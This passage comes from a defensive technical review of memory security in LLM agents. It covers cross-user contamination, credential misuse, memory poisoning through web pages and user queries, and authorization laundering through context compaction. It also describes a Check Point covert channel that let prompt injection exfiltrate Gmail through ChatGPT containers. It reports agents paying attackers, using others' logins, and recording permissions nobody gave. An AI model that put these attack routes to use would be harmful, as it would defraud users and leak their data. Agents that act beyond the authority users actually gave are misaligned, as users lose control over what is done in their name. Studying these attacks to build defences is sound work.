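| eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 6% |

Each dataset has only three semantic conventions, so the differences between types may come from the choice of examples. But the figure for transformation on Slack may be low because an unwanted formatting rule rarely makes a chat message wrong.

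Most of the failures were hard to notice because the agent gave a confident wrong answer. This happened in 98% of the failures on eICU and 59% on MIMIC-III. In the other MIMIC-III failures, the agent gave no answer, probably because altered code breaks more easily in a database with more complicated tables. No answer is better for the user than a wrong one, since the user can see that something failed.

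### Cleaning the words but not the code

The last column of the table shows the effect of a cleaning step that Yang and colleagues added before storage. A language model rewrites each record, keeping the task and the facts and removing anything specific to one user's preferences or way of working. If the model can't separate the two, the runtime stores nothing.

The cleaning step worked well on Slack, where the records are plain conversation. It left much more contamination in the hospital databases because the model cleaned the question but not the code stored with it. In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and said they wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning step removed the user's remark about size but kept the code, so a later user who asked for the change without that remark got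 26 instead of the correct answer, −1, which is the last reading minus the first.

A rounding rule is one function in the code, so a better cleaner could find and delete it. Procedural conventions shape the whole program, which may be why cleaning barely reduced them on MIMIC-III, from 44% to 41%. Yang and colleagues suggest having the agent write new code from a cleaned description of the task instead of copying the old code. An accounting firm whose assistant saves spreadsheet formulas or scripts would face the same problem.

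### What these rates measure

The rates measure how readily an agent misapplies a misleading record once it has retrieved it, not how often a real office would get wrong answers. The agent retrieved four of the store's five records, and the researchers had written the earlier and later questions to resemble each other, so the misleading record was nearly always among the four. The researchers also chose conventions that would cause an error if the agent reused them. They tested only GPT-4o, which is now old.

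Some of the Slack cases are debatable too. In one, a user stated the convention, "In our workspace, the #general channel is reserved for official announcements only." The agent later posted a colleague's survey in another channel, and this was counted as contamination. But the rule was for the whole workspace, and a human assistant might well have followed it.

Some websites present the rates as measurements of commercial products, although both agents are research systems. Promptfoo's *Benign Cross-User Contamination*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, is more careful, stating that GPT-4o was the only model evaluated and that no independent reproduction is documented.

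### One pool for everybody

Contamination damages integrity, but shared memory can also break confidentiality. The usual cause is *pooled retrieval*, in which one search covers every user's records and ranks them by similarity to the request. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance. Arceo and Narsing measured the same weakness in document search.

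MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, traced disclosure between users to this kind of retrieval. As *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* summarises it, the study tested three remedies on synthetic users, and each could block the path:

- partitioning, which gives each user a separate store;
- an ownership filter, which restricts the search to records that carry the user's name;
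- a check on the returned text, which drops other users' records before they enter the context window.

The three methods are not equally robust in practice. A filter works only if every path to the store applies it. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that the memory system AgentMemory failed to keep users apart, and a later bug report identified a search path that left out the filter for the agent's scope. A check on the returned text would catch another user's record whichever path fetched it, but the discarded records would already have displaced some of the user's own records from the results. With partitioning, even if a programmer forgets the check, a search can reach only the store that the session has open. None of the three methods covers traces outside the memory store, such as the caches that model servers share.

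All three also need each record to have one correct owner, which a summary may not have. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent keeps a shared "playbook" of methods that work. The playbook includes a crystallographer's preferred settings, which hint at her unpublished results. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the crystallographer's project. An ownership filter would let the colleague's session read the playbook because it belongs to the whole group.

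### Can the model judge who may know what?

If nobody can assign an owner in advance, the agent could decide case by case what to pass on. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models do this. The researchers, most of whom work for ServiceNow, built 265 office scenarios in which several people share an agent system and one of them needs a decision, such as a meeting time or a hospital discharge.

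Every fact in a scenario has one label for whether the task should use it and another for who may know it. For example, a colleague's agent arranging a meeting needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment then. The personnel office may know about the appointment. Every task has a solution that reveals nothing it shouldn't.

They ran eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a strong instruction to protect privacy and no memory beyond the conversation.

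| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts passed on (average) | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with everybody's data | 36.8% | All, by design | 61.5–83.3% |
| One agent per user, with a coordinator | 26.4% | 10.8–25.0% | 33.7–71.2% |
| One agent per user, messaging one another | 19.0% | 10.2–33.6% | 39.3–71.1% |

Giving each user a separate agent reduced leaks, largely because the agents shared less information overall, including facts the task needed. In every arrangement, at least 79.6% of runs either leaked something or missed a necessary fact.

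Gupta and colleagues then gave each messaging agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a private memory store and a shared one that every agent could read and write. The agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. But the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. Leaks of inappropriate facts in the messages fell, from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest prompt, because agents looked things up in memory instead of asking. An auditor who read only the messages would have concluded that memory had improved privacy.

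In the single-agent arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never mentioned personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%). It revealed 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision. Many facts in the last group wouldn't embarrass anyone, so the averages in the table overstate the harm to privacy. The averages also count a fact as leaked if it got out in any of three runs. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark on who may know a fact in only 80.6% of cases, so the right answer is sometimes unclear even to people.

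### Somebody else's password

In PiSAs, a hidden fact counts as leaked once it is in a store that the wrong user's agent can read, even if no agent acts on it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measures what happens next when the stored fact is a password.

If the firm's assistant saves its clients' logins for the tax office's website in a shared memory, a search made while working for client B may return only client A's login. The assistant may then sign in as A and file B's return in A's account, which is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The website will accept the return because the password is genuine.

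So and colleagues split the probability of harm into three factors:

Pr(harm) = Pr(exposed) × Pr(used | exposed) × Pr(account changed | used).

The experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and a shared store filled with 763 past logins. In the main configuration, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. But the agents rarely used one, so exposure alone would greatly overstate the danger. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash used another user's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, and in three of 60 when the notes were worded as facts about the current user.

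In a stress test, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with someone else's working login and varied only how the memory described that login. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the other person's account.

| How the memory presented the login | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a record, with no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 28 |
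| As a record, with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| In a sentence about an earlier session, with no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| In the same sentence, with the owner's name | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The records also came with a remark that the agent could use them to log in directly, so only the first two rows and the last two can be compared with each other. Across all seven models and both sets of tasks, adding the name to the sentence cut misuse from 92 of the 305 runs to one. A general instruction to use only the requester's own logins helped much less, leaving 25 of Sonnet's 31 cases of misuse.

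An owner's name is still only text in the context window. When the memory wrongly listed the current user as the owner, misuse returned in up to 32 of 35 runs. The name therefore has to come from the login that opened the session. Developers can't reliably add it later, because a language model guessed the owners of unnamed notes correctly only 69% of the time, and never when the username was a phone number. Only partitioning the store by user removed exposure.

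Ordinary tests can miss this kind of harm. In 29 runs, the agent used another user's account and still passed AppWorld's check that it had done the task. In one of these runs, it bought the requested earbuds with the other user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

### What sharing gains

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that firms shouldn't respond to these failures by banning shared memory altogether. Employees often do similar tasks, and if every user's memory is separate, each assistant has to learn the same lessons from scratch.

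ShareMem separates *experience*, meaning how to do a kind of task, from *preferences*, meaning what one user wants. Preferences never leave the user's own store. Experience goes through two reviews, both by a language model. In the first, the model turns a finished task into a general procedure in the user's own store and replaces specific values with blanks. In the second, the model compares each accepted change with the shared pool and decides whether to add, merge or drop it. A shared procedure for ordering food might include a step to look up the user's preferred options, which the agent reads from that user's store.

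Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem with four models. The middle columns give the results for one of them, Qwen 3.6-27B.

| Test | No memory | User's own memory | With reviewed sharing | Gain from sharing, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed on websites | 36.9% | 43.1% | 47.2% | 2.35 to 4.10 points |
| Personal service tasks completed | 7.0% | 26.9% | 29.1% | 1.25 to 2.46 points |
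| Coding score, out of 100 | 2.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 0.16 to 2.91 points |

The user's own memory provides most of the benefit, and sharing adds a few points, depending on what the user's assistant has already seen. When the assistant had no experience of the website in the task but another user's did, sharing added 4.10 points. It added 1.30 when about half the tasks were on a familiar site, and made almost no difference (−0.13) when nearly all were. At the accounting firm, a shared store would help a new client but probably not one who had been there for years.

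Sharing memory also passes on bad lessons. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with recordings of the agent's own attempts, some of them unsuccessful, scores fell by 5.90 points with shared memory but only 1.53 with separate memories.

They also tried pooling users' preferences. They labeled each preference with its source, normally reserved at least seven of every ten places for the current user's preferences, and told the agent in the prompt not to follow other people's preferences over the user's own. On average, this did worse than ShareMem with every model, and some agents still followed other people's preferences. One agent ordered a user's milk tea hot because somebody else drank it that way, and attributed the choice to the user, who had wanted extra ice. Another paid for a business-class flight when the task required economy.

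Such copying accounted for 3.45% of the failed service tasks and 3.38% of the failed coding tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. A language model judged which failures were due to copying, and nobody counted the cases it missed. The labels worked less well here than the names beside passwords in So and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that the prompt allowed the agent to treat other people's preferences as weak hints, whereas the agent has no proper use for a stranger's password.

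### Separate stores or a reviewed one?

The firm's choice affects who can read a note, whether the note is still right for the reader, and how much the assistant learns.

| Design | Disclosure to other clients | Contamination | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, no filter | Any client's note may turn up for any other | Any user's habits may become the rule | Every lesson reaches everyone, good or bad |
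| One store per client | None through memory, if each session opens only its own store | Only among people who work for the same client | Each client's assistant repeats the others' mistakes |
| One store per client and a reviewed shared store | Only what the review misses | Also whatever the review wrongly treats as general | General procedures reach new clients |

By default, the firm should keep a separate store for each client. On all three of Hu and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement came from the user's own memory, which carries no information between clients. But separate stores don't prevent contamination within one client. If a bookkeeper working for A uses "last year" to mean the accounting year that ended in March, the assistant can apply that meaning to the work of a colleague who needs the calendar year and give the wrong total, even though both are allowed to read every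 figure. To prevent this, the assistant should record in the note who set the convention and for which task, and ask before applying it to someone else's work.

A reviewed store is a named intermediary, like R, the reviewer in charge of the firm's template library, and needs an entry on the list of permitted flows. Whoever reviews a lesson has to remove A's details and state when the lesson applies. "The tax office rejects this form if box 7 is empty" would be safe to share if it specified the version of the form, since next year's form may differ.

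A language model shouldn't be the only reviewer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, model-based cleaning left contamination of 33% and 41% where the records included code. ShareMem's results measure agents' performance, not how often private details got through the reviews. If the firm publishes 200 notes a year and the review misses a client's detail in 1% of them, two notes a year would each expose a client's detail to the sessions of 49 other clients.

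A person could do the final check if the pool stays small. In the coding test, ShareMem's three shared pools ended with 40, 17 and 1 entries, while pools that only grew ended with more than 460 each and gave worse results. An employee could read 40 short procedures in an afternoon, reject any that contained a client's name or figures, and send back any that included saved code so that someone could rewrite the code from the description.

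Passwords should be kept outside both kinds of store. The runtime can hold them and use only those of the current session's client, so the model never has to work out whose they are.

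## How does an attacker use memory to carry instructions across a boundary?

Notes in memory affect what the assistant does even when the passwords are kept elsewhere, and some of those notes are based on text that strangers wrote. *Memory poisoning* is an attack that gets an agent to store harmful text, which influences later sessions.

Suppose the accounting firm pays bills for client A. On Monday, an employee asks the assistant to look up a supplier's delivery terms. An attacker has tampered with the supplier's website, and the page also lists the attacker's bank account as the supplier's new one. The assistant answers the question, and when the session ends, the model writes a summary that includes the new account number. On Thursday, another employee opens a new session and asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. The runtime retrieves the summary, and the assistant sends the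 payment to the attacker's account.

| Step | Label the text should have | What an agent without source records does |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the supplier's page | ({ }, untrusted) | Marks the text as a tool's output |
| It opens A's ledger in the same session | ({A}, untrusted) | Adds the ledger to the same context window |
| The model writes a summary | ({A}, untrusted) | Saves it without a source |
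| A new session loads the note | ({A}, untrusted) | Presents it as the assistant's own knowledge |
| The assistant requests the payment | ({A}, untrusted), so the policy engine refuses | Pays |

The label is lost when the runtime saves the summary (third row). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) finds that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

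A filter on incoming documents would find nothing in Thursday's session, because the employee's request and the invoice are both genuine and the assistant doesn't open a web page. Even a runtime that tracks labels within each session would treat this one as trusted, because the note arrived without a label. Starting a fresh session removes an ordinary prompt injection, so the attacker has to get it into the context window again, but a poisoned memory can carry over into later sessions after one successful write.

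### An ordinary user as the attacker

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory by asking it questions, without access to the memory store. The attack, MINJA, works against agents whose users all share one store. For example, an attacker with a normal user account asks questions that lead the agent to reason as though one patient's records were filed under another patient's number. The runtime saves these exchanges. By the end of the attack, the saved questions look ordinary, and only the reasoning stored with them is wrong. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the search retrieves the saved exchanges as examples, and the agent looks up the second patient instead.

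They tested three agents, with nine pairs of victim and substitute for each combination of model and dataset. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the false reasoning, and 76.8% of other users' later requests about the victim went wrong. The second figure varied a lot:

| Agent and data | Model | Later requests misdirected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, MIMIC-III (swapping patients) | GPT-4 | 57.0% |
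| Medical records, eICU (swapping drugs) | GPT-4 | 90.0% |
| Online shopping (swapping products) | GPT-4 | 77.4% |
| Online shopping (swapping products) | GPT-4o | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions (shifting the answer) | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 68.9% each |

Requests that had nothing to do with the victim mostly still worked, so the firm wouldn't notice a general decline.

Filtering the attacker's queries didn't solve the problem. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o what kind of substitution to look for, it caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on MIMIC-III but none of those sent to the shopping or question-answering agents. When given a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught some of these but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical queries.

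The memory stores in these tests were nearly empty at the start, and the harmless records added during the attack didn't mention the victim. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried MINJA on a medical agent whose memory already held six correct records, two of them about the victim.

| Correct records stored beforehand | Records retrieved per question | Success with GPT-4o-mini | Success with Llama 3.1 8B |
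|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

When only a few records are retrieved into the context window, correct records about the victim can displace the poisoned ones. Retrieving more records leaves room for both, which makes the attack more effective again.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. That is plausible for a patient with a long history, but the size of the whole store matters less than the number of correct records close to the victim's question. A client who joined the accounting firm last week has few correct notes to compete with false ones. Dong and colleagues also got mixed results when they raised the number of unrelated harmless queries from 25 to 100. Attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80%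 on eICU and the shopping site. The retest used only one pair of patients and two small models, so its 6%, like MINJA's 76.8%, is not a general rate.

### A stranger as the attacker

MINJA crosses the boundary between users who share a memory store, so giving each user a separate store would block it. Dash and colleagues studied an attacker who has no account and can only write text that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. They excluded stores shared between users, so their results apply to an assistant that already keeps each user's memories separate.

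They identify four ways in which text gets into long-term memory:

| Type of write | What sets it off | How a stranger's text could get in at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Text tells the agent to remember something | A letter contains such a sentence, and the model treats it as the employee's |
| Standing policy | The system prompt tells the model to save useful facts | A web page states a false fact that looks useful |
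| Compaction | The context window fills up or the session ends, and the model summarises it | Several documents repeat a false claim, so the model considers it important |
| Learned procedure | The agent turns a finished task into a reusable routine | A step that the attacker suggested becomes part of the routine |

Only the first type needs anything that resembles a command. In the others, the model decides for itself that the text is worth keeping.

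Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases. In each one, an agent does a task that exposes it to the attacker's text. The researchers then check whether the harmful content is in memory, and run a second session to test whether it changes the agent's behaviour. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. "Followed" in the table is the share of stored entries that affected the second session.

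| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Instruction that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of an earlier success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
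| Harmful step in a learned procedure | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

An attack has about a 5% chance of working from start to finish on OpenClaw and a 43% chance on Hermes, based on multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results. Both systems run the same model, so the difference comes from how they use memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent searches it. A firm that wants an assistant to remember more with fewer reminders is therefore choosing the more exposed design.

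Hermes can also refine its own procedures. If a procedure runs without an error, Hermes treats every step as confirmed, including the attacker's, and later versions of the procedure may depend on that step.

Existing injection filters missed many of these attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four tested, detected 84% of the attacks that contained a visible instruction or trigger but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Retraining or adapting the filters to memory attacks helped little. A sentence giving a supplier's new bank account contains nothing suspicious, and whether it is harmful depends on who wrote it.

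The rates come from one model, and for email, Slack and web tasks the test put the attacker's text next to the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it. The test also labelled that text as untrusted, which a real deployment might not do. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that, without a defence, poisoned memory moved 55 to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Poison that arrived through a tool's result or another agent did more damage than poison that a user typed in. Cleaning the stored text reduced the overall rate to 27%, but the rate for the hardest cases was still 37%.

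Some earlier demonstrations were less realistic. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one attack through web pages had to store the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system could stop it by removing duplicates.

### A summary that passes inspection

A firm might try to catch poisoned notes by checking each summary before saving it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hostile language instead of planted instructions. In 200 pairs of simulated online discussions, the first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive. Later agents had neutral instructions and read a running summary of the discussion plus the message they were answering. A classifier scored each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

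Every summary passed, including those of hostile discussions, which scored 0.085 on average. To see whether these summaries still had an effect, the researchers defined a gap. If *M* is the summary, *v* the next message and τ the threshold,

gap(τ) = E[tox(*v*) | tox(*M*) < τ, hostile start] − E[tox(*v*) | tox(*M*) < τ, neutral start].

With GPT-4o-mini, the next message scored 0.141 on average after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one, a gap of 0.140. Some of that gap came from the previous message, which the agents could also read, and it fell to 0.097 when they read only the summary. A summary can leave out every insult and still describe a conflict in a way that leads the next agent to join in.

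| Where the researchers intervened | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.140 |
| Rewrote the finished summary | 0.086 |
| Kept toxic messages out of the summary but not the transcript | 0.103 |
| Removed toxic text from each message before storing or summarising it | 0.0004 |

Checking the finished summary was too late because the classifier could no longer detect what was wrong with it. But the effect depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 0.015 even without a defence.

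The payment example has a similar weakness, although the experiment doesn't show that planted instructions survive the same way. Once the model has summarised the supplier's page, no filter can determine from "the supplier's account is now 4417" whether the number came from the employee or a stranger. Several of the 2026 papers call this loss of origin *laundering*.

### Permission after a long session

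Memory can also make untrusted text appear trusted within a single session. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, the runtime has a model summarise the earlier part and replaces that part with the summary, a process called *compaction*. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines how compaction affects systems that decide an agent's permissions from the user's request.

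One such system, Progent, has a model read the user's request and write a policy listing the allowed tool calls. Ordinary software then blocks all other calls. If the user asks only how much she spent in March, the policy allows no payments, so an instruction planted in a bank record can't cause one.

Progent treats the latest user message as the user's own words. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and each time the runtime inserted the model's summary of the conversation as a user message. If Progent then writes a new policy, it treats that summary, including anything the attacker contributed, as the user's request. In one example, the summary listed a blocked payment as unfinished work, and the new policy allowed exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

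The newest models recognised planted instructions well. In tests, two of them flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that mentioned it. But the models rarely flagged an account number written as plain data. Fei and colleagues tested this by having a user state her landlord's account and then ask what a notice from the landlord said. The notice gave the attacker's account, without any instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

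| What the policy writer read | Policies that allowed payment to the attacker |
|---|---|
| The summary, with GPT-4o writing the policy | 91% |
| The summary, with GPT-5.5 writing the policy | 59% |
| The user's own messages, with either model | 0% |

In a further run, an agent actually paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

Better summaries can't fully solve this, and Fei and colleagues prove why. Consider any system that sees only text, with nothing outside the text to show who wrote which part. Let *p*ᴸ be the chance that it accepts an account number when a legitimate source wrote the notice, and *p*ᴬ the chance when an attacker did. Then

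*p*ᴸ − *p*ᴬ ≤ TV(*P*ᴸ, *P*ᴬ),

where TV measures how different genuine and forged text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the attacker copies the landlord's style perfectly, TV is 0, and a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices also accepts 95% of forged ones. If TV is 0.2, it still accepts at least 75%. Planted instructions are easier to catch because a genuine notice has no reason to address the model.

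The remedy is to keep the user's messages separate from the summary. Ordinary software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and carries the full sequence through compaction unchanged. The policy writer receives only these messages, while the agent still reads the summary. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy allows nothing. In 40 attacked sessions, with the agent reading the summary, seven attacks succeeded without this safeguard and none succeeded with it.

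That comparison slightly overstates the gate's benefit. Moving the summary out of the user's position alone also stopped all the attacks in those sessions, and the agent completed 18 tasks, compared with 19 when the gate was added. But the move also hides the user's earlier messages from the policy writer. In the rent test, a policy based only on the last request failed to restrict the payee every time.

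The flaw also depends on the researchers' choice to have Progent write a new policy for each request. Progent normally writes its policy once, at the start of a session, so a later summary can't change it. The researchers changed this because the agent completed only 12% of users' second tasks with a fixed policy, compared with 68% with a new policy for each request. And if the user says "pay whatever the letter asks", her instruction lets the letter specify the account, so the gate can't help until somebody verifies the letter's source.

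### Reports from real products

Codex has a reviewer called Guardian that checks risky actions against what the user authorised. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Guardian to treat a compaction summary as the assistant's text instead of the user's. Fei and colleagues rewrote summaries in saved session files to include a request the user never made. The earlier version of Guardian approved the attacker's action in 5 of 33 cases and the later version in none. These numbers are small. In the researchers' own version of the rule, a forged record still got through if the agent could write to the saved session file.

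The same loss of origin happens without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary recorded the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised, and an OpenAI report that a model in training wrote prompt injections into its own summaries. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) presents a benchmark for memories that record permissions nobody gave. At the firm, a partner might allow the assistant to send A's draft accounts to the auditor this once, and the note of that permission might omit "draft" and "this once".

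Security companies have disclosed memory attacks on commercial assistants too. Cisco's MemoryTrap affected Claude Code and Varonis's CoSnitch affected Microsoft Copilot, and both flaws have since been fixed. Dash and colleagues cite further cases involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. The attacks therefore extend beyond research prototypes, but none of the experiments measures how often criminals use them.

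### What separate stores leave open

With 50 clients, separate stores close all 2,450 paths through memory from one client to another, but they leave open one path from the web to each of the 50 clients. The tampered page got the note into A's own store, where A's own session read it. The text crossed only one domain boundary, from the web to A, which the firm had allowed so that the assistant could look things up. The attacker's text can then influence anything A's later sessions do, including what they send from A's mailbox.

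An attacker can also poison many separate stores at once. If all 50 clients' sessions consult the same website for tax rates, one false statement on it could end up in 50 notes.

If a poisoned note contains an instruction for the assistant to email A's accounts to an outside address, the reader rule still blocks the email because the accounts have their own label. But the note itself needs an integrity label to stop the payment to the wrong account.

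### Labels that survive a summary

The runtime has to attach such a label when it saves the note, so that the note's authority depends on its sources. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this *origin-bound authority*. As Fei and colleagues summarise it, an attacker can erase an untrusted origin by getting the agent to rewrite the text in its own words, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or planting several sources that appear to confirm one another. Louck proves that no defence based on the text's content can be sound against this. His design fixes the text's origin when it is written to memory, and anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted.

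*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a rule that summarising must not increase authority. For a note *m* based on sources *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ,

authority(*m*) ≤ min(authority(*s*₁), …, authority(*s*ₙ)).

This applies the join from the integrity labels to memory. The system stores each note with its source, its level of trust and a history of its changes, and checks these before a risky action. The assistant may therefore use the supplier's page to answer a question about delivery times, but not to choose where to send money. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing memory systems by giving them the same claim from sources with different authority and checking whether the resulting notes still permit different uses.

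Under this rule, most of the assistant's notes will be untrusted, because clients' letters are untrusted. If the runtime summarises a whole session in one note, a single web page also lowers the authority of everything the employee said. The runtime can avoid this by writing separate notes. It can put the supplier's details in an untrusted note and use ordinary software to copy the employee's instruction to use formal language, word for word, into a trusted one.

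Asking a model to judge whether a memory is trustworthy doesn't replace recording where it came from. Sunil and colleagues used a model and automatic checks to score each new memory, and stored those above a threshold. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, of which 54 were poisoned, and gave every one of them the highest possible score.

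### Expiry and confirmation

Expiry dates limit how long a poisoned note can do harm. If the firm pays the supplier every month and keeps the false account number for two years, it could make 24 wrong payments. If unverified notes expire after 30 days, it would make one or two. But if the expiry date reset each time a model rewrote the note, a false claim could survive indefinitely, so each summary should inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources.

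Expiring old entries gives less protection when an attacker can choose when to poison the memory. Dong and colleagues note that a user of a shared store can poison it just before the victim asks a question. Sunil and colleagues' system also lowered the trust scores of old entries, but when they simulated retrieval after the attack, the system would not have filtered out any of the 54 entries.

For payments and other serious actions, the last defence is to ask a person. Louck's design requires the user to approve each such action separately, and the agent can use each approval only once. The approval has to happen outside the conversation, because an employee who types "yes" to a harmless question may unknowingly be approving a planted note. In Dash and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw stored the instruction that waited for the user to agree to something more often than any other, at 67.9%.

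The firm's payment screen could use the runtime's records to show that the account number comes from a web page the assistant read on Monday, that it differs from the one used last month, and that nobody at the firm has checked it. The employee can then call the supplier on a number the firm already had.

The same records help if the firm discovers the attack later. By then, other summaries and saved procedures may include the false account number in different words, so the firm has to delete those as well as the original note. If each note lists its sources, the firm can find and delete everything derived from the tampered page. Otherwise, it would have to read every note or discard A's whole memory.

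## What do isolated deployments still share underneath?

Deleting every note derived from the tampered page cleans A's memory store. But text from A's sessions may remain in caches, logs and temporary files on machines that serve other customers. The firm's list of permitted flows doesn't cover these places, because it names only domains such as A's records and the public web.

Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a program someone else wrote, and wants to be sure it can't pass the data on, even to its own author. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program could encode the data in the amount on its bill, which its owner will see. It could also open and close a file so that another program can tell whether the file is in use, or vary how hard it works, which slows down other programs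 on the machine by an amount they can measure.

Security engineers now sort most such paths into two kinds. In a *storage channel*, one program changes something the system stores and another program reads the change. In a *timing channel*, one program changes how long something takes and another program measures the delay. Even a slow channel can do damage. If a program signals one bit each time it opens or closes a file, and does so ten times a second, it can leak a 2,000-character ledger page at 8 bits per character in about 27 minutes.

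Lampson's safest rule was that a confined program may not call any other program. An assistant under that rule couldn't install software or use a model server. Lampson also gave a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call only programs that are trustworthy or confined in the same way.

### A clipboard in the package service

The Gmail leak that Check Point demonstrated between ChatGPT accounts went through the internal service that every account's *container* used to download software packages. A container is a walled-off working area on a shared machine. OpenAI had given these containers no direct internet access and no way to contact one another.

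The service also let users attach text or data, called properties, to the items it stored. In June 2026, Check Point's researchers found that a container in one account could read a property moments after a container in another account had written it. They published the finding in September as *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*. TechRadar quotes them calling the package metadata "a shared clipboard" between the containers.

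This is a storage channel, and it can carry far more than an open or closed file can, because it can hold whole documents. It has the same structure as the accounting firm's template library. Every container could read from and write to the service, so every account had an indirect path to every other account, even though OpenAI had blocked all the direct ones. The containers needed the service only for downloads, so read-only access would have been enough. The lattice rules would also have prohibited the writes.

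The victim's own session has to write the data to the clipboard, and an ordinary session has no reason to. The attacker therefore first had to use prompt injection to get an instruction into that session. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) lists three ways to do this: a malicious prompt, a shared conversation, or a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that another user has configured.

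| Flaw | What it supplied | What was missing without the other flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A session that used the victim's permissions for the attacker | A hidden way to get the data to the attacker's account |
| Writable package service | A path between accounts, in both directions | A reason for the victim's session to put anything on it |

In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's ordinary question and, in the same session, read their connected Gmail account and sent the result to the attacker's container. According to CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026), the attacker could also send the hidden task through the same channel. So the text planted at the start presumably didn't have to specify what to steal, which would make it harder for a filter to recognise.

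InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the attacker needed no stolen password and no malicious software on the victim's computer. How much the attacker could take depended on which services the user had connected to ChatGPT, which might include Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub. ChatGPT displayed a small "Talked to Gmail" label only after it had read the mail, so even an attentive user would have seen the label too late.

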